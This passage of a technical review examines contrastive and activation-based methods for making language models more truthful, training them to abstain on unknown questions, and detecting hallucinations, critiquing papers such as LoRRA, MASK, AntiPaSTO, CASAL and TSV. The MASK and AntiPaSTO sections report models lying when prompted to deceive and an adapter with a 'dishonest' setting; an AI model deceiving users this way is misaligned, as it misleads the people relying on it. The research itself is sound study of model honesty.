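| Round 3 | 0.4908 | 0.2582 | 0.2705 |
| Round 4 | 0.5128 | 0.3145 | 0.2705 |

On LLaMA2, most of the improvement comes in the first round, which only matches LoRRA. The later rounds add about 32 correct answers out of 817 questions. On LLaMA3, the final model beats LoRRA by two questions, and even its best score is not far above guessing.

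Alpaca's result depends on which baseline is right, 0.2807 or 0.2007. The two differ by one digit, so one may be a misprint. If the untrained model scored 0.2807, the first three rounds all made it worse, and the reported gain of 3 points comes entirely from the fourth. If it scored 0.2007, the gain is more than 11 points.

The most serious flaw is that checkpoints were chosen by their scores on TruthfulQA, the same benchmark used for the final results. A score near 30% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so picking the best of many checkpoints could add a few points by luck. Each chosen checkpoint then becomes a target for the next round, so the effect of selection carries over. This can't plausibly explain LLaMA2's 19-point gain, but it could account for much of the improvement over LoRRA and for Alpaca's 3.4-point gain.

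The positive guidance model also scored lower than the negative one, with an MC1 of 0.2448 against 0.2583, and MC2 showed the same order. The MC1 gap is only about 11 questions and could be chance, but the method assumes that the positive model scores clearly higher. The activations did not differ much either. In 500 triples, the unmodified example was on average 30.9 units from its truthful version and 32.5 from its untruthful one, with standard deviations of 21.2 and 16.3. Wu and colleagues regard the two distributions as significantly different, but they overlap almost completely.

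A transfer experiment raises further doubt about the guidance. When LLaMA2's positive model guided Alpaca, Alpaca scored 0.2472, slightly more than the 0.2447 it reached in the first round with its own positive model. Alpaca is based on the first LLaMA, which was pretrained separately from LLaMA2, and Zhang and colleagues found that TruthX editors usually did damage when moved between separately pretrained models. If activations from an unrelated model work just as well as targets, the information they encode about truth may matter little.

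The training data also match the task poorly. Wu and colleagues describe the guidance models as trained on data with and without hallucinations, but the labels in their main dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, record whether a response is safe, so accurate instructions for picking a lock might count as unsafe and a harmless fabrication as safe. Wu and colleagues found little change on general knowledge tests and in summaries, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged the models. But the gains are hard to attribute to the iterative contrast, because LoRRA, which has no guidance models, already achieves most of the largest gain.

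### Honesty and accuracy

Zou and colleagues present their TruthfulQA result as an increase in honesty. They define a truthful model as one that avoids false statements and an honest model as one that asserts what it believes. By these definitions, a model that repeats a popular misconception while its activations favour the right answer is dishonest.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, which shares four authors with *Representation Engineering*, argue that truthfulness benchmarks mostly measure accuracy rather than honesty. They define a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives to neutral questions. A response is a lie if it contradicts that belief and aims to mislead, and a belief is inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. A model that always places the Java Trench in the Pacific is honest but wrong, and training it to be more honest won't correct the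 error. A model that normally says the Indian Ocean but says the Pacific when a prompt gives it a reason to deceive someone is lying.

Among 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60 respectively.

LoRRA also raised honesty scores on prompts that pressure models to lie, by 6.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 13.1 for Llama-2-13B. A system prompt asking for honesty raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers count as honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B, without training its weights, raised its score on the same benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The models are too different for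 these figures to show whether LoRRA or steering works better.

### AntiPaSTO

A newer method, *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), trains for honesty without using any answers. Each example is a pair of prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", followed by the same text and ending before the model responds. Clark puts the overlap between the two activations at about 95%, and reasons that if the model would say "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other, the small remaining difference must help determine the answer.

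The method trains an adapter with two active settings, +1 and −1. Let $d$ be the difference between the honest and dishonest activations with the adapter off, and let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the changes in that difference at the two settings. Training tries to make this quantity negative:

$$a = \cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d)\,c$$

If one setting widens the gap along $d$ and the other narrows it, the cosines have opposite signs and their product approaches −1. If both widen it, the product is positive. The factor $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the changes stay within a small set of relevant directions. The loss trains the separation between activations but has no term that pulls examples of the same class together, so it isn't contrastive in the strict sense either.

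Two constraints protect the output. The first penalizes the adapter for moving more than $0.3\sqrt{H+0.1}$ of the next-token probability, where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the original prediction. This limit is about 9% when the model is certain of the next token and about 43% when the entropy is 2. The second constraint requires the two settings to shift the model's preferences in opposite directions. The honest setting varies between training runs, so Clark must identify it afterwards on a small validation set.

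LoRA didn't work with this loss. Clark instead decomposes each weight matrix into input directions, output directions and strengths, then rotates the input directions and adjusts the strengths. On Gemma-3-1B, replacing this adapter with LoRA cut the main score from 21.4 to 1.0. Removing the limit on probability shifts cut it to 5.2.

That score, Steering F1, comes from yes-or-no questions about moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell your boss a white lie after a late night. It rewards answers that flip in the intended direction, subtracts those that flip the wrong way, and penalises flips on control questions that honesty shouldn't affect. Clark trained on 800 pairs and tested on 1,360 dilemmas. The table compares the method with a simple instruction to be honest or dishonest. The scores for the three largest models are the best from exploratory runs.

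| Model | AntiPaSTO, F1 | Instruction, F1 | AntiPaSTO, control answers flipped (%) | Instruction, control answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 19.9 | 50.6 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.9 | 17.2 | 67.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 8.3 | 45.3 | 26.1 |

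AntiPaSTO usually has the higher F1 score. On Gemma-3-1B, a more carefully engineered prompt scored 13.0, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But AntiPaSTO also has large side effects. On the same model, it flipped 30% of the answers it was meant to change and 47% of the control answers, which concern things like a favourite colour. One of Clark's printed examples also doesn't fit the description neatly. All three of the OLMo-3-7B-Think model's answers recommend the white lie, and support for it is higher at both active settings than with the adapter off.

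None of this tests whether the model states more facts correctly. The closest evidence comes from a few arithmetic questions among the controls. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, the log-odds in favour of the correct answer rose from 0.1 to 0.7 at one setting and fell to −0.3 at the other. Clark counts such changes as side effects, but they would be the main result in a study of hallucination. A test on questions whose answers are known to be stored in the model would show whether the changes are meaningful.

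## Can a model be trained to abstain when it does not know?

When a model never learned a fact, steering it towards truth can't help, and the best it can do is abstain. Training it to abstain uses a different contrast, between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers can measure this difference in the activations at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, so the wording and length of the answers don't affect the measurement.

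### Signals before the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters favoured answering over abstaining before they generated a token. Their measure was the score of the most likely first token of an answer minus that of the most likely first token of an abstention. This margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. However, the models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen-3.5-9B to 41% for Gemma-3-4B.

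The models' components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small network that read these components' activations was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin was, so the activations contain information about answerability that the models don't fully use. However, two of the three datasets pair each question with text that may lack the answer, and recognising that an answer is missing from a text is different from recognising that the model never learned a fact.

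The simplest way to use such a signal is a steering vector. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built 64 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the subject exists, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. Adding the difference in mean activations between the two sets to a middle layer of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often on invented subjects, but also on real ones.

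The vector also overlaps slightly with the direction for refusing harmful requests (cosine similarity 0.19). When Itai and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction, the model made up an actress for an invented film character it had previously said it couldn't recall. Making a model less likely to refuse may therefore also make it hallucinate more.

### CASAL

A fixed vector pushes every question towards abstention. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), at Meta and New York University, instead train one layer to push known and unknown questions in opposite directions. They describe the method in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. CASAL works as follows on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

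1. Sample ten answers to each question. If at least seven are correct, label the question known. If at least seven are wrong, label it unknown. Discard the rest.
2. Record the residual stream after layer 16 at the question's last token, and average it over each group.
3. Subtract the known average from the unknown average to get a steering vector $v$.
4. Give each question a target activation. Add four times $v$ to the activations of unknown questions and subtract four times $v$ from those of known ones.
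5. Train part of the feed-forward module in that layer to produce the targets, and put the new weights back into the model.

If $a(x)$ is the original activation for question $x$ and $\alpha$ is the strength, the targets are

$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha v & \text{if } x \text{ is unknown} \\ a(x) - \alpha v & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the squared distance between the trained layer's output $\hat{a}(x)$ and the target, averaged over each group:

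$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}} \lVert t(x) - \hat{a}(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}} \lVert t(x) - \hat{a}(x) \rVert^2$$

Suppose known questions average 0 along $v$ and unknown questions average 1. At strength 4, their targets average −4 and 5, so the gap is nine times as wide.

Training with this loss is regression, since each term compares one activation with a fixed target. The targets come from a contrast, as they do in LoRRA. An appendix to the paper calls the loss contrastive, but it isn't in the strict sense, because no term compares two questions.

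The trained layer doesn't see the labels, so it has to infer from its input whether the model knows the answer. Let $p$ be the probability, given that input, that the question is unknown, with both groups weighted equally. The output that minimises the squared error is the average of the two possible targets, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\hat{a}(x) = a(x) + \alpha(2p - 1)v$$

At strength 4, the activation for a question with $p$ = 0.95 would move by 3.6 times $v$ towards abstention. With $p$ = 0.05 it would move equally far the other way, and with $p$ = 0.5 it wouldn't move. A single layer can only approximate this rule. In effect, CASAL learns a probe and steers according to its output, whereas contrastive activation addition adds the same vector for every question.

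### Results on unknown and known questions

Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model attempts. They detect abstentions by searching the response for set phrases, and don't check whether an attempted answer is right. A response can also abstain and then hallucinate. Asked about the song "I Wanna Be A Hippy", the trained model said in one sample that it couldn't find much information, then attributed the song to Technotronic. (It is by Technohead.)

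The table compares CASAL with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two other common training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to write chosen responses, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled responses against each other. The PopQA results are for a group of questions not used in training. For TriviaQA, the models were trained on questions with Wikipedia sources and tested on questions with other web sources.

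| Method | PopQA: unknown attempted (%) | PopQA: known refused (%) | PopQA: known correct (%) | TriviaQA web: unknown attempted (%) | TriviaQA web: known refused (%) | TriviaQA web: known correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.35 | 18.19 | 91.08 | 50.74 | 7.93 | 95.82 |
| SFT | 24.02 | 20.88 | 85.74 | 35.44 | 15.10 | 90.26 |
| DPO | 24.88 | 19.19 | 84.01 | 33.77 | 16.33 | 88.13 |
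| GRPO | 24.22 | 21.10 | 80.98 | 33.12 | 18.10 | 87.27 |
| CASAL | 23.42 | 19.10 | 84.27 | 32.42 | 11.69 | 90.08 |

CASAL and the other methods all greatly reduce how often the model tries to answer questions it doesn't know. CASAL's lead is 0.6 to 3 percentage points, and the reported uncertainties are mostly 1 to 2 points. Its advantage is clearer on known TriviaQA questions, where it raises the refusal rate by about 4 points and the other methods raise it by 7 to 10.

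CASAL lowers accuracy on known questions by 6.8 points on PopQA and 5.7 on TriviaQA, about as much as SFT does. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that CASAL doesn't degrade performance on known questions. A separate comparison in the paper supports this for TriviaQA, where accuracy is 95.34%, almost the same as before training, but PopQA accuracy still falls to 85.11%. Perhaps the model in that comparison was trained on a different selection of questions.

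Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what users ask, and a system that mostly receives questions it can answer would gain little. Llama-3.1-8B can answer only 3,565 PopQA questions and fails on 9,931. With that mix, the rates in the table imply that CASAL prevents about 21 attempts at questions the model can't answer for each correct answer it loses. On the web part of TriviaQA, where the model can answer 51,862 questions and fails on 18,803, CASAL prevents only about 1.2 such attempts per lost answer.

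It's hard to tell what replaces the lost answers. The untrained model's accuracy and refusal rate on known PopQA questions add up to 109%, so at least 9% of its responses are counted as both correct and refusals. The phrase search matches fragments such as "difficult to" and "do not have" anywhere in a response, which would flag some ordinary answers as refusals. The printed list of phrases may also be incomplete, because it lacks "unable to verify", which recurs in the trained model's sample responses.

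### Data and computing costs

CASAL's main advantage may be that it needs little training data and computation. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. Yang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 30 times less computation per token than LoRA. Training with LoRA runs the whole model to compute a loss on the output, while CASAL's loss needs only one layer and one token position. CASAL trains in two to five minutes on a single high-end graphics card.

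The estimate covers only the training step, not sampling ten answers to every question, recording the activations, or testing layers to find a good one. SFT and DPO also need the sampled answers in this comparison, so counting all the steps would reduce CASAL's relative advantage.

The hallucination rate fell as training separated the activations for known and unknown questions, and a curve fitted to the relationship had $R^2$ = 0.945. This is consistent with the separation causing the abstentions, but additional training could also have increased both independently.

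### Transfer and other kinds of model

Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, a set of questions about songs, films, cities and sports players. They report that the hallucination rate fell from 50.74% to 11.72%, while accuracy on known questions barely changed, from 95.82% to 95.77%. But both starting figures are the same as those for TriviaQA's web questions, and elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%. Someone probably copied the baseline from the wrong dataset, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

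The comparison with other trained models doesn't depend on that baseline. On EntityQA, SFT attempted 23.13% of unknown questions, DPO 18.30% and GRPO 12.83%. CASAL also refused fewer known questions than any of them, 13.82% compared with 17.25% to 29.84% for the others. This is reasonable evidence that the effect of CASAL's training carries over to other short factual questions.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, called experts, so knowledge might be spread unevenly among them. In OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per layer, known and unknown questions mostly activated the same experts. Yang and colleagues trained the experts and froze the router that chooses among them. Attempts at unknown questions fell by 42.9% (apparently percentage points), and accuracy on known questions didn't change.

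They also trained the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. On photographs of dishes, attempts at unknown questions fell from 72.35% to 33.34%. Refusals of known questions rose from 13.91% to 25.44%, while accuracy on them rose from 76.72% to 90.36%. A model that refuses more known questions would not normally answer more of them correctly, and the refusal rate and accuracy after training again add up to well over 100%. On landmarks, attempts at unknown questions fell from 75.78% to 31.25%, with no increase in refusals of known ones.

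### Adaptive Contrastive Learning

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of ITI, use a contrastive loss in the strict sense in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*. As in CASAL, they sample several answers per question, but they keep the questions that CASAL would discard. They use two thresholds to divide the questions into known, uncertain and unknown.

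The loss compares hidden states for the question followed by an answer, so it acts on activations. It has the InfoNCE form, with one positive and one negative for each anchor:

| Question | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Reference answer | The model's own correct answer | "I don't know", or a wrong answer |
| Uncertain | Reference answer | Reference answer | The model's wrong answer |
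| Unknown | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | The model's wrong answer |

For uncertain and unknown questions, the anchor and the positive are the same text. Unless random noise in training makes the two copies differ, their similarity is already 1, so the loss can't pull them closer and can only push the wrong answer away.

Li and colleagues add ordinary next-token training, which acts on the outputs. When the next-token loss is larger than the contrastive loss, they multiply the contrastive loss by the ratio of the larger to the smaller. At their temperature of 0.01, a positive at similarity 1 and a negative at 0.9 give a contrastive loss of about 0.00005, which would normally have almost no effect. But if the next-token loss is 1, they multiply the contrastive loss by about 22,000, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that are already well separated.

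The main score, the truthful rate, is the percentage of all questions answered correctly plus the percentage correctly refused. The table shows these two percentages in that order. All training used TriviaQA.

| Model and test | Instruction to say "I don't know" | Fine-tuning | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 37.4 + 29.6 | 28.0 + 45.2 | 37.3 + 40.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Natural Questions | 19.7 + 41.4 | 32.8 + 27.5 | 21.8 + 45.4 |
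| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 50.8 + 5.9 | 31.4 + 40.8 | 24.4 + 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Natural Questions | 23.6 + 20.8 | 4.8 + 65.4 | 9.3 + 67.7 |

The contrastive loss raises the truthful rate by 1 to 7 points over fine-tuning in every row. On TriviaQA, Llama regains the correct answers it lost in fine-tuning. Mistral's correct answers fall from 50.8% to 24.4%, but its truthful rate still rises. On Natural Questions, Mistral's truthful rate is 77.0%, but it answers only 9.3% of questions correctly. The other 67.7 points come from refusing questions that count as unknown, so a model that refused every question would score at least 67.7%.

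Some of the gain over fine-tuning may come from how each method treats uncertain questions. The fine-tuned baseline seems to learn to answer them with "I don't know", while the contrastive method learns the reference answer. In tests on Llama, leaving out the contrastive loss for unknown questions lowered the truthful rate only from 78.2% to 78.0%, so the loss seems to help more on uncertain questions than on unknown ones.

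Raising the lower threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made Llama much more cautious. Its correct answers fell from 42.7% to 15.7%, and its correct refusals rose from 34.5% to 57.9%.

Abstaining doesn't supply the missing fact, and Simhi and colleagues say the model needs an external source for that. In a test on 1,000 questions, giving the contrastively trained model relevant Wikipedia passages raised its correct answers from 44.5% to 58.4%. Its correct refusals fell from 22.4% to 12.8%, as one would expect when the model can answer more questions.

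### Contrasts between outputs

Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting (RCSP) trains neither the model's weights nor an editor for its activations. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, place a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors, in front of each question. For Gemma-3-12B, this takes 40 vectors and about 1.2 million trainable numbers, roughly 0.009% of the model's size. The contrastive part of the loss is

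$$L = (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CE}(a) + \mu\,\mathrm{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(h) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

$\mathrm{CE}$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an abstention $a$, a factual answer $f$ or a hallucinated answer $h$. $\mathrm{KL}$ penalises departures from the original model's predictions, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are weights. During Gemma's training, $\mu$ rises from 0.4 to 0.9, which shifts the emphasis from abstaining to answering. A second loss trains the model on ordinary factual answers.

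Every term in RCSP's loss acts on output probabilities, so this isn't contrastive learning on activations, although the soft prompt does change the activations. RCSP also doesn't check which questions the model can answer. Each question in the contrastive set has both an abstention and a factual answer as targets, so the model can't learn from the labels when to abstain and when to answer.

This may explain why the results are modest. Gemma hallucinated on four fewer of the 217 TruthfulQA questions (65.90%, down from 67.74%) and gave one more factual answer. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it still hallucinated on 86.33% and abstained on only 3.33%, slightly less often than before. Llama-3.1-8B improved more on WebQuestions, where hallucinations fell from 52.00% to 41.33% and factual answers rose from 45.00% to 51.67%. But on HaluEval, its abstentions fell from 6.33% to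 1.33% and its hallucinations rose by one percentage point.

A loss on the model's outputs can target the decision to abstain more directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trains visual question-answering models to choose whether to answer or abstain before they generate the rest of the response. Its contrastive loss makes the correct continuation more probable after the right choice than after the wrong one. Raising the weight of this loss from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of correct choices from 82.33% to 86.33%.

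## Can contrastive training help detect hallucinations?

A detector estimates how likely an answer is to be false, without changing the answer. A system can then show a warning, look up the fact or withhold the answer. If the model's activations for true and hallucinated answers overlap, contrastive training might separate them and make the detector more accurate.

### The Truthfulness Separator Vector

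The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) tries to do this with a single trained vector. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference. It looks like a steering vector but has no effect on what the model writes. The model first answers normally. It then processes the question and answer again, and this time TSV adds the same vector $v$ to every token's activation at one layer:

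$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The strength $\lambda$ is 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and goes in between layers 4 and 9, depending on the dataset.

Every answer gets the same vector, but the remaining layers are nonlinear, so the shift can affect two answers differently by the time they reach the last layer. If those layers were linear, all the answers would shift equally and stay as mixed as before.

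Let $r$ be the last token's activation at the final layer, rescaled to length 1. Each class $c$, truthful or hallucinated, has a prototype $\mu_c$, a vector of length 1 that serves as the centre of its cluster. The probability that the answer belongs to class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, \mu_c \cdot r)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\kappa\, \mu_{c'} \cdot r)}$$

where $\kappa$, set to 10, controls how tight the clusters should be. Training minimises the average of $-\log p(c \mid r)$ for the correct class by changing $v$, while the language model stays frozen. After each step, the prototypes move 1% of the way towards the current average of their class. The final score for a new answer is $p(\text{truthful} \mid r)$, and the detector flags answers that fall below a chosen threshold.

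Here is an example in two dimensions with invented numbers. The truthful prototype is (1, 0) and the hallucinated one is (0, 1).

| Answer | $r$ without the vector | Score | $r$ with the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.48 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.88 |
| Hallucinated | (0.71, 0.70) | 0.52 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.12 |

Without the vector, the detector ranks the hallucinated answer as slightly more truthful than the true one. With the vector, the similarities for the true answer are 0.8 and 0.6. Their difference times 10 is 2, so the score is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88.

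This loss is contrastive, though it compares answers with class prototypes rather than with each other. It is the contrastive loss from the first section with a temperature of $1/\kappa = 0.1$, where the only positive is the prototype of the answer's own class and the only negative is the other prototype. Using prototypes takes about 320 comparisons for 160 answers, instead of 12,720 for all pairs, and the result doesn't depend on which answers share a batch. But it assumes that each class forms one cluster. A pairwise loss that sums the positives inside the logarithm allows a class to form several clusters, because an answer needs to be close to only some of the answers in its class.

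### Learning from unlabelled answers

Park and colleagues label only 32 answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. After 20 training passes through these, they use the partly trained detector to label further answers. They assign these labels using optimal transport, which finds the best overall fit to the detector's predictions while keeping the classes in fixed proportions. If they simply gave each answer its more probable class, a detector that leans towards "truthful" would label nearly everything truthful.

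For $M$ unlabelled answers, let $P_{mc}$ be the predicted probability of class $c$ for answer $m$, divided by $M$, and let $Q_{mc}$ be the label weight to assign. The problem is

$$\min_Q \; -\sum_{m,c} Q_{mc} \log P_{mc} - \epsilon H(Q)$$

subject to

$$\sum_c Q_{mc} = \frac{1}{M}, \qquad \sum_m Q_{mc} = w_c$$

The first constraint gives every answer the same total weight. The second sets each class's share of the total weight to $w_c$, the fraction of labelled answers in that class. $H$ is the entropy of the assignment, and the small weight $\epsilon$ (0.05) keeps the labels slightly soft. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until both constraints hold.

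Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being truthful, and half of the labelled answers were hallucinated. A threshold of 0.5 would label all four truthful. Optimal transport labels the first two truthful and the last two hallucinated, with over 99% of each answer's weight on its assigned label.

The last two labels are doubtful, so a filter follows. It computes the cross-entropy between each assigned label $q$ and the prediction $p$,

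$$\Omega = -\sum_c q(c \mid r) \log p(c \mid r)$$

and keeps the 128 answers with the lowest values. In the example, the values are about 0.11, 0.22, 1.20 and 0.92, so a filter that kept two answers would drop both of the doubtful ones. Training then continues for another 20 passes on the labelled and selected answers together. The selected labels were 95.3% correct on TruthfulQA and 89.1% correct on TriviaQA. This second stage raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.809 to 0.842 on TruthfulQA and from 0.712 to 0.761 on NQ Open, a version of Natural Questions.

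### Accuracy and label budget

The table compares TSV with perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on unmodified activations. SciQ contains science questions.

| Model and detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
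| Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TSV, 32 or 64 labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TSV, all labels | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAPLMA, all labels | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TSV, 32 or 64 labels | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TSV, all labels | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.762 |

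With a few dozen labels, TSV beats the fully supervised SAPLMA in seven of the eight cases, sometimes narrowly. Eight labels were too few. However, TSV used more than 32 labels in total, because Park and colleagues chose the layer for each dataset using another 100 labelled answers.

A TSV trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA itself. It transferred well between quite different question sets, although both ask for short factual answers.

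The labels are a weakness, because Park and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, TSV's score for Llama on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751, while its score for Qwen hardly changed. SAPLMA's score for Llama fell by about as much, so TSV still scored higher.

It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrastive clusters. When Park and colleagues removed the vector and classified answers by the prototypes alone, the AUROC was only 0.522 on TruthfulQA. But the prototypes start in random directions and move 1% at a time, so 20 updates would leave them mostly random. The full method can compensate by moving the answers towards the prototypes. A fairer control would use the actual class averages. Training a LoRA adapter with the same loss gave an AUROC of 0.836,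 almost the same as TSV, but used about 800 times as many trainable parameters.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) gets a similar improvement without prototypes. The method inserts a few trainable vectors into the input of a frozen model and trains them together with an ordinary linear classifier on the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.762 with a plain linear probe to 0.856 with PEP on TriviaQA, and from 0.700 to 0.734 on MedQA, a medical exam. So part of TSV's advantage probably comes from adjusting how the model processes the answer, regardless of the loss. Transfer between datasets was much worse than Park and colleagues found. Gemma-3-12B's detector, trained on two datasets and tested on a third, scored 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on MedQA and 0.516 on mathematics problems.

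### A contrastive network on text embeddings

*Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that applies a pairwise contrastive loss to embeddings from BERT, a separate and much smaller language model, rather than to the activations of the model that wrote the text. BERT turns each sentence into 768 numbers. A two-layer network trained with the supervised contrastive loss maps these to 128 numbers, and a further layer reduces them to 32. The method then links sentences whose BERT embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85 and trains a graph attention network, which classifies each sentence partly by its neighbours.

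BERT gives a sentence the same embedding regardless of which model wrote it. If one model recalls a date and another guesses it, and both write the same sentence, the embedding won't capture any difference in their activations. The detector can therefore learn what false sentences tend to look like, and perhaps some facts, but not whether a model recalled or guessed what it wrote.

Nonkes and colleagues had Llama-2-13B write true and deliberately misleading statements for 2,000 biomedical questions, with eight misleading statements to every three true ones. The detector sorted them into four classes, one for misleading statements and three for different kinds of true statement. Adding the contrastive step raised average recall on the test set from 0.483 to 0.514 (guessing gives 0.25), but lowered precision from 0.560 to 0.543. On the training set, recall rose from 0.507 to 0.824, so most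 of what the contrastive network learned didn't generalise. The test may also be too easy, because statements about the same question could appear in both the training and test sets, and a true statement would often have a labelled near-copy as its neighbour.

### PARALLAX and benchmark artifacts

Many published detectors have high reported scores on benchmarks that supply the false answers, but confounded pairs like those described earlier can inflate such scores. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure this inflation by running 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models, using six datasets. Four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put ready-made answers in the text the model processes. The other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain answers that models wrote freely and that people or another model then labelled. RAGTruth's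 answers draw on supplied documents.

As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text-similarity score that does not use the model's activations. The table compares its AUROC with those of some of the detectors.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.00 | 0.87 | not applicable | not applicable |
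| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Contrastive activation addition, used here to score an answer by its similarity to a difference in mean activations, appears to detect hallucinations perfectly on HaluEval, but the control does almost as well. The researchers' own detector, DRIFT, is a linear classifier trained on differences between activations at four upper layers. When the researchers repeated the HaluEval test with answers the model wrote itself, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

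Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only supervised probes such as SAPLMA and DRIFT detect hallucinations well. Both had an average score of 0.88 on HaluBench across 12 models. Several detectors that need no labels, including HaloScope, did little better than chance on most datasets.

The fall in DRIFT's score is strong evidence that ready-made answers inflate results, and it fits Namjoo and colleagues' finding that six surface features are almost enough to detect hallucinations on HaluEval-QA. The control is weaker evidence because its formula compares the hallucinated answer with the correct one, which a real detector wouldn't have. HaluBench may also have artifacts, since the control scores 0.77 there, although the paper's text gives the score as about 0.50. All 12 models also have the same 250 correct and 250 hallucinated answers, so they were apparently processing answers that other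 systems had written.

The failures reported in *PARALLAX* are also uncertain. HaloScope scored 0.706 on TruthfulQA in Park and colleagues' experiments with a smaller Llama model. The version in *PARALLAX* omits the classifier that HaloScope normally trains, which may explain some of the difference. *PARALLAX* also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its own table lists 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much activations differ between repeated answers.

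*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a more favourable result on RAGTruth. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, always using the model's own answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.780 on RAGTruth and perplexity scored 0.708. Their averages on question answering were 0.810 and 0.760. On news summaries, no detector exceeded 0.68 for any of the four main models, with one exception, at 0.70.

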